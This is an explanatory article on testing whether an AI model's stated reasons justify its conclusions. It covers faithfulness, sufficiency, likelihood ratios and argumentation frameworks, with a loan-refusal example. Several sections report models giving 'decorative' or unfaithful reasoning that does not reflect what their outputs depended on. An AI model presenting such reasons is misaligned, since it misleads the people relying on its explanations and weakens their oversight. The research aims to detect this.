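# Testing whether an AI model's stated reasons are enough to justify its conclusion

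## What it means for reasons to be enough

Large language models usually give reasons along with their answers. A model that marks an essay lists the essay's faults, and a model that recommends a medical test explains what in the patient's notes calls for it. Readers use those reasons to decide whether to accept the answer. Philosophers of argument and computer scientists who study AI explanations both use the word "sufficient", but they mean different things by it. The philosophers have long asked how much support a claim needs from its premises, while the computer scientists have mostly asked whether the reasons a model gives are the ones its output depended on.

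A bank might ask a model whether to grant a personal loan, and the model might advise refusing it for three reasons: the applicant recently made two late payments, already has high debt, and has spent only a short time in their current job. Lenders often cite such reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes sample refusal notices in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, and the first has a box for each reason: delinquent credit obligations, excessive obligations in relation to income, and length of employment.

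It is harder to say whether the three reasons together justify a refusal. Each makes the applicant look like a somewhat worse risk, but none shows how much worse, and people with late payments, debts and new jobs do repay loans. Instead of refusing, the bank could use another form in the same appendix to make a counteroffer, turning down the terms requested and proposing others. The three reasons could justify lending a smaller sum without justifying a refusal.

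### The terms, applied to the loan

A model's *stated reasons* are the considerations it offers for its output. They may take the form of a list, an explanation or a *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step text that many models write before they answer. The *conclusion* is the answer, verdict, score or recommendation that the reasons are for, which in the loan example is "refuse". The reasons have *evidential sufficiency* if, assuming they are true, they support the conclusion as strongly as the model asserts it. A careful loan officer can judge this from the three facts and some knowledge of lending, without access to the model. If the officer finds refusal defensible but the model wrote that the case for it was overwhelming, the model's conclusion is under-supported.

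*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. The loan reasons are very plausible, partly because they are so familiar. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what the output depended on. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a set of tests for models that pick out parts of a text as their rationale, separates the two, since readers may find a rationale agreeable even though the model did not rely on it. Comparing a model's rationale with the passages that people marked as important therefore measures only plausibility. Plausibility does not establish evidential sufficiency either, because a hurried reader may accept three familiar reasons without checking whether together they justify the conclusion.

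To find out what an output depended on, researchers change what the model sees. In *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026), researchers gave a model a short text about where objects stand in relation to one another, asked about two of them, and had the model cite the sentences that supported its answer. They then showed it only the cited sentences and checked whether the answer stayed the same. In a separate run, they removed those sentences from the text and checked whether the model replied "don't know".

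Reasons have *behavioural sufficiency* if the model gives the same output when someone removes other information but keeps those reasons. In the loan example, the bank would show the model only the three facts from the application and check whether it still advised refusal. A reason has *necessity* if removing or altering it, which researchers call *ablation*, changes the output. To test this, the bank would delete the late payments and check whether the model now advised approval.

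A set of reasons can pass one of these behavioural tests and fail the other. Suppose the application also records a bankruptcy, which the model leaves out of its reasons but which would be enough by itself to make it refuse. The three stated facts might still produce a refusal by themselves, but deleting any of them would not change the decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a bare list of features could mean either that the output depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. Researchers have not agreed on one definition of faithfulness. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, acknowledges this and uses a working definition that requires the reasoning and the answer to take a consistent stance and changes to the reasoning to affect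 the answer.

Behavioural sufficiency means the reasons are enough for the model to produce the same output, while evidential sufficiency means they are enough to justify the conclusion to a person judging the case. A model that refused every loan applicant would pass the keep-only test whatever reasons it gave, because its output would never change, but no loan officer would take that as a sign that the reasons warrant refusal.

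### Support and reliance

The loan advice raises two questions: whether the reasons support "refuse", and whether the model relied on them. Every combination of answers is possible.

| | The model relied on the three reasons | The model did not rely on them |
|---|---|---|
| **They support "refuse"** | Applicants with this record default too often for the bank to lend safely, and the three facts led the model to advise refusal. | Applicants with this record default too often for the bank to lend safely, but the applicant's postcode led the model to advise refusal. |
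| **They do not support "refuse"** | Applicants with this record nearly always repay, but the model treats the three facts as decisive. | Applicants with this record nearly always repay, and the applicant's postcode led the model to advise refusal. |

People have long worried that lenders will give good reasons that played no part in their decisions. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give its principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues trace part of the motive to discrimination, because without a demand for accuracy, a lender could cite something innocuous when the real reason was the applicant's race or sex. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, therefore requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must name a factor it used, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see what it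 has to do with creditworthiness, but it does not have to explain how the factor counted. Because the requirement covers only what the lender relied on, a notice can fully meet it without giving the applicant any reason to think the refusal was justified.

Language models produce the same mismatch. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) calls reasoning steps "decorative" when the answer seldom depends on them. In one experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether 100 pieces of text were positive or negative in tone, and the steps it wrote had a necessity rate of 14.1%. When told to explain why each step was necessary, the model wrote more steps (17.6 on average, up from 12.3), but the rate rose only to 15.4%. A prompt that asked it to go through the indicators of tone one by one produced a rate of 20.6%, against 11.9% for the original prompt, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. A step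 with low necessity may still have contributed, since a model can use several steps that support the same answer and reach it without any one of them.

A model can also accurately state the reasons it relied on when those reasons do not support its conclusion, and tests of faithfulness count this as a success. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) asks a *model judge*, a language model that rates another model's output, whether a reasoning trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Its instructions allow a trace with a mistaken intermediate conclusion to count as faithful because it truthfully represents "a flawed but genuine reasoning" path. This is right for a test of faithfulness, but it means that a high score does not show that the answer should be believed.

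Passing one test is no evidence of passing the other. Evidential sufficiency is about whether the reasons support the conclusion, given the facts about the world, while faithfulness is about whether a particular model relied on those reasons. Two models might refuse a loan and state the same three reasons, when one relied on those reasons and the other relied on the applicant's postcode. The loan officer must judge the reasons equally sufficient in both cases, though only the first model is faithful. If the economy then improves and borrowers with this record start to repay much more often, the reasons no longer justify the refusal, even though the model still relies on the same information.

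*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses small artificial problems to illustrate how models that reason differently can produce identical text. Each problem has a prompt, an intermediate step that follows from it, and a solution that follows from the step. A stepwise model works out the solution from the step it has written, while a skip-step model works it out directly from the prompt and ignores the step. If the step and solution are both correct, the two models' outputs are the same, so a consistent chain of reasoning cannot by itself show that the model reasoned that way. In some models, the reasons that support the conclusion may well tend to be the ones the model relied on, but somebody would have to measure both support and reliance to know.

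### Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency

The most widely used account of when reasons are enough comes from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in everyday language. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, who founded the field as a separate subject in the 1970s, proposed three criteria for a good argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* sets out. The premises must be *acceptable*, meaning true or otherwise reasonable to grant; *relevant*, meaning they give at least some support to the conclusion; and *sufficient*, meaning they give enough support to justify accepting it. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair looks back on thirty years of criticism and argues that the criteria still have a place, though in "much-modified roles".

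On the loan, acceptability is a matter of whether the payments really were late, or whether the bank mislaid them. Relevance is a matter of whether late payments have any bearing on future ones. The model's reasons probably pass on both counts, and so does almost any list of sensible-sounding considerations, which is why such lists persuade. Sufficiency is the only criterion of the three that asks how much support the reasons supply in total. (Acceptability comes in degrees too, but those are degrees of confidence in a premise, and one can be certain of the two late payments without knowing how much they count.)

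*A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency* (Godden and Zenker, 2016) distinguishes relevant reasons from sufficient ones by how they change the conclusion's probability. P(C) is the probability of the conclusion before anyone hears the reasons, and P(C|R) is its probability given the reasons. The reasons are relevant if they raise the probability by any amount, so that P(C|R) > P(C). They are sufficient if they raise it from below a threshold *t* to at least *t*, so that P(C|R) ≥ *t* > P(C). The context sets *t*.

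Sufficiency also applies to the reasons as a group. Johnson, whom Godden and Zenker quote, calls it "a global requirement, applying to all the premises taken together". According to the notes on Johnson's theory in McMaster University's *Ralph Johnson*, the group needs enough types of evidence and enough evidence of each type. The loan advice does fairly well on types, since it covers payment history, debt and employment, but less well on quantity, since it cites only two late payments.

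Reasons that are too weak individually can be enough together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a murder case in which a witness saw the accused fire, the bullet matches his gun and he had threatened the victim by e-mail. None of these facts proves guilt, but together they may make it likely. Godden and Zenker work through a case with four independent reasons, each moderately more common if the claim is true (25%) than if it is false (15%). The claim's probability starts at 17% and rises to about 25% with one reason, just under 50% with three and about 61% with all four. Someone who rejected each reason as insufficient alone would miss their combined support for the claim. It would also be a mistake to accept the claim after three reasons just because all three are relevant, since it would still be more likely false than true. The reasons also need to be independent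 to be counted this way. If the loan applicant paid late because of the high debt, the bank should not count those two facts as wholly separate evidence.

Some reasons are enough on their own, while others are enough only in combination. The CFPB commentary mentions automatic-denial factors, such as a past bankruptcy or the applicant being a minor, any one of which is enough for denial under a lender's rules. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, use this distinction to test how models explain verdicts on offensive text. They argue that one serious insult is enough to make a message toxic, so each reason for a "toxic" verdict should suffice alone, whereas a "not toxic" verdict needs all its reasons to hold at once. They asked four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, for a verdict with reasons, and then asked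 whether the full list was enough and whether single reasons were enough or could be dropped. The first explanations were plausible, but the models often failed to uphold their own reasons under the follow-up questions. The scores depend heavily on how confidently a model words its replies, so they measure its consistency with itself, and a careful reader might judge the reasons differently.

### How much support a conclusion needs

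A stronger or broader conclusion needs more support. *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation* (Gurcke, Alshomary and Wachsmuth, 2021) reproduces a student's argument that governments should spend more on preventing illness and on health education. Its only concrete evidence is an anti-smoking campaign in Turkey that improved the lives of the young people who quit. Experts labelled the argument insufficient, probably because it reasons from a single example. The same campaign would be decent evidence that some such campaigns help. In the loan example, the three reasons easily support "this applicant is riskier than one with a clean record". "Refuse this loan" needs more support, and "this applicant will default" needs much more. The three reasons cannot support "no lender should give this person credit".

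How strong the reasons must be also depends on the harm a mistake would do. Courts use "balance of probabilities" for some questions and "beyond reasonable doubt" for others, and Godden and Zenker note that the threshold can even drop below one half under a precautionary principle, which calls for acting on an unlikely but very harmful possibility. Similarly, a bank may lose most of the sum if it lends to a defaulter but only the profit if it turns away a good customer, so it can reasonably refuse a loan when the risk of default is well under 50%. The applicant has something different to lose, and may need the money for a car to get to work. Anyone who judges the reasons to be "enough" therefore has to say whose losses they are counting.

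The standard for sufficiency rises again when there is known counter-evidence. Johnson held that an argument in the full sense has a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer answers objections and deals with alternative positions. The notes in McMaster University's archive connect this with what Johnson and Blair called "global sufficiency". Suppose the applicant's file also contains ten years of punctual payments and a letter showing that the job change came with a large raise. The three reasons are still true and relevant, but they are no longer enough unless the model explains why they outweigh the rest of the file, or why a smaller loan would not meet the concern.

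### Right answers with inadequate reasons

Whether the reasons are enough does not settle whether the conclusion is correct. Suppose the bank follows the advice to refuse the loan and later discovers that the applicant invented the employer. Refusal was the right decision, even though the three stated reasons did little to support it. Conversely, an applicant whom any prudent lender would refuse may borrow from another bank and repay every instalment. Reasons that fall short of proof can be adequate and still occasionally lead to a false conclusion.

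A record of correct answers is a poor guide to the quality of a model's reasons, because a conclusion can be acceptable before anyone gives a reason for it. Godden and Zenker's definition excludes such conclusions with the condition *t* > P(C). If nine in ten applicants for a product are bad risks, a model that always advises refusal will be right nine times in ten, whatever reasons it gives.

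## Calculating how far reasons support a conclusion

To decide whether the three reasons for refusing the loan are enough, a loan officer needs to know how much each one raises the chance of default and how to combine them. Researchers calculate this in two ways. Likelihood ratios, from probability theory, depend on how common each reason is among borrowers who default and among those who repay. Quantitative argumentation, a branch of symbolic AI, needs only a score between 0 and 1 for each argument, which a language model can supply for almost any text. Quantitative argumentation is therefore easier to apply to a model's stated reasons, but harder to check.

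### Likelihood ratios and the weight of evidence

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If 30% of a bank's past defaulters had two recent late payments when they applied, against 10% of the borrowers who repaid, late payments have a ratio of 3 in favour of "this applicant will default". A ratio of 1 would make them irrelevant, and a ratio below 1 would count against the claim. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

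posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before anyone considers the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. When several reasons are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply.

Suppose that 10% of applicants default, so the prior odds are 1 to 9, and that the likelihood ratios are 3 for the late payments, 2 for the high debt and 1.5 for the new job. The combined ratio is 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9, which makes the posterior odds even and the probability of default 50%. The reasons have made default five times as probable, but "this applicant will default" is still as likely to be false as true. If the bank wanted 80% confidence before asserting it, the odds would have to be 4 to 1, which would require a combined ratio of 36.

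But if a default costs the bank six times what a good loan earns, refusing the loan is the better choice once the risk of default exceeds one in seven. The new job alone, with its ratio of 1.5, raises the risk to exactly one in seven.

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the *weight of evidence*. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) traces results about it to the statistician I. J. Good and to Alan Turing, whose work on it goes back to the 1940s. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each reason contributes a fixed amount. In base 10, the three loan reasons weigh 0.477, 0.301 and 0.176, totaling 0.954, while the 80% standard requires 1.556. Evidence on the other side has a negative weight. If ten years of punctual payments were four times as common among borrowers who repay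 as among those who default, they would subtract 0.602 and lower the probability of default from 50% to 20%.

### Counting the same reason twice

The ratios can be multiplied only if the reasons are independent both among defaulters and among borrowers who repay. Within each group, knowing that someone paid late must not change the chance that they also have high debt. If the "high debt" consists of the missed instalments, the second reason adds nothing to the first, so the combined ratio is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and the probability of default is 33%. The model would still list three reasons, although the applicant's file may show that two of them are the same fact.

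Most overlaps are partial. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a formula for what a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a claim C once the first, E₁, is known:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The right-hand side is large when E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely if the claim is also true. If E₁ makes E₂ nearly certain, both probabilities are close to 1 and E₂ adds almost no support for the claim. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The one that Barrett and colleagues examine relies on a developer hearing quickly about new kinds of cyberattack. The developer might monitor criminals' chat groups and receive reports from companies' security teams. How much each source adds to the other depends on how many attacks it would catch that the other misses.

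Treating related facts as independent can have serious consequences. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) gives the example of Sally Clark, a British mother accused of murdering her two infants. An expert witness took the chance of one sudden infant death, about 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring is valid only if the deaths were independent, but siblings share genes and a home.

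### A high probability or a large shift

Because a claim may have been probable to begin with, Barrett and colleagues compare its probability before and after the evidence, using measures that include these two:

Keynes(C, E) = log( P(C|E) / P(C) )

Eells(C, E) = P(C|E) − P(C)

The loan reasons raise the probability of default from 10% to 50%, which gives 0.70 on the Keynes measure (in base 10) and 0.40 on the Eells measure. For the product where nine in ten applicants are bad risks, the model might advise refusal only because the applicant has a new job. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, that reason raises the probability from 90% to 93%. The conclusion is much more probable than in the first case, but the stated reason contributes only 0.01 on the Keynes measure and 0.03 on the Eells measure. The two measures can also disagree. Reasons that raise a claim's probability from 1% to 5% score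 the same 0.70 on the Keynes measure as the original loan reasons, but only 0.04 on the Eells measure, so a figure for "strength of support" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

The opposite mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, is to treat a large shift in probability as a high probability. Cuellar gives an example adapted from a real murder trial. Police found a zipper tab in the defendant's garden that was consistent with one missing from the victim's jacket. About 5 million such tabs were in circulation, and Cuellar guesses that there were another 500 million of other kinds. A match is then about 101 times as probable if the tab came from the jacket as if it did not. But the prior odds that this tab, out of all of them, came from the jacket were 1 to 505 million, so the posterior odds are still only 1 to 5 million. European forensic guidance has experts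 describe a ratio of 50 as "moderate" support and one of 5,000 as "strong". A juror could easily mistake these descriptions of the shift for statements of how probable the conclusion is.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford extended this approach to everyday argument in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007). They argued that an argument's strength depends on its content and on what the audience already believes, not just on its form. For example, "this drug is safe, because no trial has found side effects" can be a good argument, even though textbooks class the argument from ignorance ("nobody has shown that it is false") as a fallacy. If the trials would flag a dangerous drug 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, finding nothing gives a ratio of 9 in favour of safety. If the trials were so small that they would flag a dangerous drug only 10% of the time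 too, the ratio would be 1 and the argument would give no support.

### Where the numbers come from

A lender can estimate its likelihood ratios by counting past borrowers, and can then check whether the ratios are calibrated. Under Noé and colleagues' definition of calibration, a ratio of 9 should appear nine times as often when the claim is true as when it is false. Few of the reasons that language models give have comparable records of past cases.

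Barrett and colleagues used a model to estimate the missing probabilities. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, roles such as economist or policy analyst, and had them revise their estimates over as many as five rounds after seeing one another's answers. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. The researchers then asked the panel about possible flaws in a safety case. It gave a 67% probability, for example, to the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. The estimate varied by only about 6 percentage points over ten runs, so the method is repeatable, but there was no outcome to check the 67% against. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 people who work on safety cases had a negative view of numerical confidence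 methods and one had a positive view.

The loan calculation also assumes that the reasons are true and that each one adds support. Some arguments, however, work only if every part holds. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven independent, necessary components and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. Adding another necessary premise to such an argument lowers confidence in its conclusion, whereas adding another independent reason for refusing the loan would raise confidence in the refusal.

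### Scoring a network of arguments

Quantitative argumentation calculates the strength of a claim without using likelihoods. Its basic structure, a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*, is a set of arguments joined by links of support and attack (hence "bipolar"). Each argument has a *base score* between 0 and 1 for its strength on its own. A formula then adjusts each score for the arguments that support and attack it, starting with the arguments furthest from the claim and ending with the claim itself.

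Most of the work on language models uses a formula called DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, set it out in two steps. The first combines supporters with strengths s₁ to sₙ into a total support, S:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

The attackers combine in the same way into a total attack, A, and either total is 0 if there are no arguments on that side. The second step moves the claim's base score, b, towards 1 or towards 0:

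- if S is greater than A, final strength = b + (1 − b)(S − A)
- otherwise, final strength = b − b(A − S)

For example, a claim might have a neutral base score of 0.5, two supporting arguments scored 0.6 and 0.5, and one attacking argument scored 0.3. Total support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and total attack is 0.3. Support exceeds attack by 0.5, so the claim's score rises halfway from 0.5 to 1, reaching 0.75.

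If the same claim has five supporters of only 0.3 each and no attackers, total support is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, and the claim rises to about 0.92. A single supporter of 0.8 would raise it only to 0.90. Five weak reasons therefore raise the claim more than one strong reason does, and a model can easily write five weak reasons.

It is sometimes right for weak reasons to add up this way. One supporter of strength 0.3 raises the claim's score from 0.5 to 0.65. If those scores were probabilities, five independent reasons of that strength would raise it to about 0.96 under Bayes' rule. But if the five are rewordings of one reason, the score should stay at 0.65, and DF-QuAD has no term for overlap. The result also depends on how hard anyone looked for objections, because one attacker of strength 0.8 would lower the score with five supporters from 0.92 to 0.52.

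The choice of formula also affects the score. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) uses an alternative called quadratic energy, which adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. It scores the five-supporter claim at 0.85 and gives 0.70 to the claim that DF-QuAD scored at 0.75. Both formulas sensibly raise a claim's score for support and lower it for attack, but neither has a special link to how often such claims turn out to be true.

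### Language models that argue both sides

Argumentative language models, or ArgLLMs, apply this method to a model's own arguments. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced them for judging whether a claim is true. The model writes an argument for the claim and an argument against it, and may then write one for and one against each of those. The same model gives every argument a base score. The claim either starts at 0.5 or gets a base score from the model, and DF-QuAD then computes the claim's final score. The verdict is "true" if the final score is above 0.5.

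In a later system, *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), three small open models each write up to three arguments about a claim, and a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scores them. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds a contest in which a model judge compares every supporting argument with every attacking one and picks the more persuasive of each pair. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original design but varies how the model arrives at its scores.

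All three used the same kinds of test claim: common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), questions that require combining several facts (StrategyClaim) and medical exam questions (MedClaim). Half of the claims are true, so guessing would score about 50%. The accuracy figures below follow that order and are for versions with one layer of arguments. The last column gives the scoring model's accuracy without the argument framework, either with a direct answer or with a reasoning trace, whichever was higher.

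| System | Who writes the arguments | Who assigns base scores | Accuracy | Scoring model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM, as tested by Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, for the claim too | 81.6%, 74.2%, 71.8% | Not tested |
| MArgE, from Ng and colleagues | Three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | GPT-4o-mini, for the claim too | 83.7%, 79.7%, 71.5% | 80.2%, 79.4%, 76.0% |
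| ART, from Wadhwa and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, adjusted by contests | 79.4%, 75.8%, 69.0% | 83.6%, 82.4%, 76.0% |

Setting out the arguments improves accuracy little or not at all on these tests. MArgE is slightly more accurate than its scoring model on two sets and less accurate on the third, while Llama 3.3 70B is more accurate on all three without ART. Adding a second layer of arguments, as Wadhwa and colleagues did, also reduced the accuracy of the Llama version, to 63.0%, 58.2% and 56.0%. All these models are small by current standards, and the results may not apply to stronger ones.

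The researchers' main case for these systems is that their explanations are faithful by construction. The verdict follows from the arguments and scores by a fixed formula, so anyone can delete an argument and calculate exactly what changes. Ordinary reasoning traces don't allow this calculation. But the guarantee covers only the last step, from the arguments and scores to the verdict. If the model gives an argument 0.6, the formula shows how that score affected the verdict but not what the score depended on.

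The claim's own base score is a larger gap. When Ng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the claim as well as the arguments, accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points on average. This score is a prior, the model's opinion of the claim, and no stated reason supports it. It can outweigh the reasons. A claim that starts at 0.9, with a supporter of 0.3 and an attacker of 0.6, finishes at 0.63, and the system calls it true although the attack was twice as strong as the support. The versions that start at 0.5 are therefore a better test of whether the stated reasons are enough, and with that setting MArgE's accuracy was 71.5%, 69.5% and 58.0%.

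### Whether the base scores mean anything

The main objection to these calculations is that a language model's base scores are uncalibrated, and small errors in them can reverse a verdict. In the worked example that ended at 0.75, suppose the model had overrated the supporting arguments, which should have scored 0.4 and 0.3, and underrated the attacking argument, which should have scored 0.6. With the corrected scores, the claim would end at 0.49 and the verdict would be "false".

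It is also unclear what it would mean for a base score to be calibrated. A likelihood ratio of 3 describes frequencies, which a bank can compare with its records, but a base score of 0.6 doesn't mean that anything in particular happens 60% of the time. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, accept that arguments have no single correct base score. Researchers mostly judge the scores by whether the final verdicts are right.

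By that test, asking the model for a number works fairly well. Zhou and colleagues compared it with three more elaborate methods, which have the model write ten versions of an argument and measure how far the versions agree. Asking directly was the most accurate method in 25 of 36 combinations of model, test set and design, and was never significantly worse than the best. However, the researchers ran each combination only once, and they had to rescale the other methods' output, which probably put those methods at a disadvantage.

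Accuracy is also a weak test of the scores. When the claim starts at 0.5 and has one argument on each side, the verdict depends only on which argument has the higher score. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give the same verdict as 0.2 and 0.1, so a model could inflate every score without losing accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which take account of the size of the final strength by penalising its distance from the truth. By this measure, asking directly came first in 18 of the 36 combinations, a less decisive lead than on accuracy.

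One reply to the objection is to train the scorer. In their 2026 system, Freedman and colleagues ran DF-QuAD on a model's scores, compared the claim's final strength with the correct answer (1 for true, 0 for false, 0.5 for uncertain), and adjusted the scoring model to reduce the error. They tested it on 750 claims, split equally among the three answers. With every base score fixed at 0.5, so that only the number of arguments on each side mattered, accuracy was 55.5%. Using an untrained model's scores raised accuracy to 58.5%. The best trained scorer reached 67.7%, compared with 63.5% when the same model answered directly.

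The training improved the verdicts but not the scorer's ability to judge how good an argument is. The researchers also had it score sets of arguments that GPT-5 had written in descending order of quality. The untrained model's ranking correlated at 0.88 with the intended order, compared with only 0.71 for the most accurate trained scorer. Adding penalties for misordering arguments and for scoring paraphrases differently raised the correlation to 0.92 but lowered accuracy to 58.4%.

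ART's contests address a different weakness: a model scoring arguments one at a time may not use the same scale for each. Wadhwa and colleagues feed the results into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into ratings, in which argument *a* beats argument *b* with probability θₐ / (θₐ + θ_b). They then average each rating with the original base score. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, this beat the plain ArgLLM method in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, the ratings are relative. They add up to 1 across the arguments about a claim, so a weak argument can get a high rating by beating weaker ones. The ratings therefore help to decide which side has the better case, but they do not show that either case is good enough. Alfano and colleagues instead adjust the scores using the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. Those probabilities reflect the model's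 confidence in its output, which can be high even when the argument is bad.

Other researchers let people make the corrections. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) is a website where users can change an argument's base score with a slider, or add supporters and attackers of their own, and see the verdict change. Each correction there applies to a single claim. Dejl and colleagues also built a system that recommends treatments for glioblastoma, a brain tumour, in which corrections carry over to later cases. A model extracts general arguments for and against each treatment from clinical guidelines, together with the conditions under which each argument applies. The system reuses those arguments for every patient, so a doctor's correction to an argument affects all later patients to whom it applies. The best version's scores matched 88% of the labels the researchers had worked out with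 an oncologist, against 86% for the same model without arguments, but other versions matched as few as 44%. The test was also lenient, since a score of exactly 0.5 counted as a match whether the label was "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended".

When a person corrects a model, their judgement replaces the model's and also needs a scale. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, describe a system in which company staff review a model's arguments about how to label equipment data. The agent that writes an argument also scores it, while any argument a reviewer adds gets a score of 0.85, however good it is. They state that the resulting strengths are "not calibrated probabilities" and that adding or removing an argument can change the outcome more than a modest change to its score. They suggest scoring arguments against a written rubric that asks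 whether the cited source applies to the case and how directly it bears on the point. Independent judges would then have to test whether different people reach the same scores and whether using the scores leads to better decisions.

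## Rating whether premises are enough for a claim

A loan officer who reads the three reasons for refusal will usually decide whether they are enough without working out a likelihood ratio or a base score for each. Researchers have asked people and models for the same kind of overall judgement on student essays, forum debates, research proposals and scientific papers. These ratings are quick to collect and don't require anyone to estimate probabilities, but they are hard to check because careful readers often disagree about whether the same premises are enough.

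### Labels on student essays

In 2017 Christian Stab and Iryna Gurevych labeled each of the 1,029 arguments in 402 persuasive student essays as sufficient or insufficient. An argument counted as sufficient if its premises "provide enough evidence for accepting or rejecting the claim", and 66% met this standard. They then trained a neural network to reproduce the labels, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.827. F1 combines how often a label is right when the program gives it with what share of the arguments that deserve the label receive it. Macro F1 is the average over the two labels. A perfect score is 1, and a program that called every argument sufficient would score about 0.40.

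Gurcke and colleagues reasoned that if the premises are sufficient, it should be possible to infer the conclusion from them, and they tried to build this relation into the test. They hid each conclusion and had the language model BART write a replacement. A second model, RoBERTa, then received the argument with the replacement added and classified it as sufficient or insufficient. The researchers also trained RoBERTa on other combinations of the text's parts to find out which ones mattered.

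| What RoBERTa received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Premises and original conclusion | 0.885 |
| Premises, original conclusion and generated conclusion | 0.885 |
| Premises and generated conclusion | 0.878 |
| Premises only | 0.875 |
| Original conclusion only | 0.553 |
| Generated conclusion only | 0.532 |

Human annotators scored 0.883 when the researchers compared them with one another on part of the collection, so the best versions matched people. The generated conclusions contributed nothing to that result, probably because the same premises can support many conclusions. Gurcke and colleagues inspected 50 insufficient arguments and found that BART had written a sufficient conclusion for 29, mostly by changing the subject or making the claim more specific. One student wrote that playing the guitar helps when studies go badly, and concluded that everyone should develop a personal hobby. BART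 instead concluded that "playing musical instrument is very important to me", which the premises support much better.

It is more worrying that the classifier given only the premises did almost as well as the best one, because it could not have been assessing how well they support a conclusion it never received. Gurcke and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise good premises, and that students who write good premises also tend to draw reasonable conclusions from them. They accept that the essays barely test sufficiency as it is defined.

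Language models may not follow the students' pattern, because they can write specific, fluent premises for almost any conclusion. A classifier of this kind might give the three loan reasons the same rating whether they were given for "refuse this loan" or for "no lender should give this person credit". Anyone using an automatic rater can test for this by keeping the premises, making the conclusion much stronger and checking whether the rating falls.

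### How far model judges agree with people

Researchers now mostly prompt a general-purpose model as the judge. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open models with 7 to 104 billion parameters. Crowdworkers had already made 13,952 comparisons among 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics, choosing the better argument of each pair or calling a tie. They made separate judgments of logic, rhetoric, and how far the argument helps to resolve a disagreement. The logic judgment covers whether the premises are acceptable and relevant, as well as whether they are sufficient.

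The best judge was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose prompt included three example comparisons from the same topic. On logic, it agreed with the crowdworker in 53.0% of comparisons. Always choosing the first argument would have matched 48.3%, and choosing at random 35.6%.

Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for this judge, which they describe as moderate agreement. Kappa is meant to correct for chance agreement, so a judge who always gives the same answer should score 0. But the researchers report 0.442 for that strategy, so their figures cannot be read on the usual scale. If the model gave each answer about as often as the crowdworkers did, the standard formula would put its kappa near 0.2. The model did better when the researchers turned all the comparisons into a ranking of arguments. Its ranking on logic correlated at 0.48 with the crowdworkers', against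 0.15 for always choosing the first argument.

Prompting the model to consider sufficiency, acceptability and relevance one by one made almost no difference. Agreement was nearly the same for logic as for rhetoric, so the judge may have been responding to general quality more than to how well the premises supported the claim. Like ART's contests, pairwise comparisons cannot show that the better argument is good enough.

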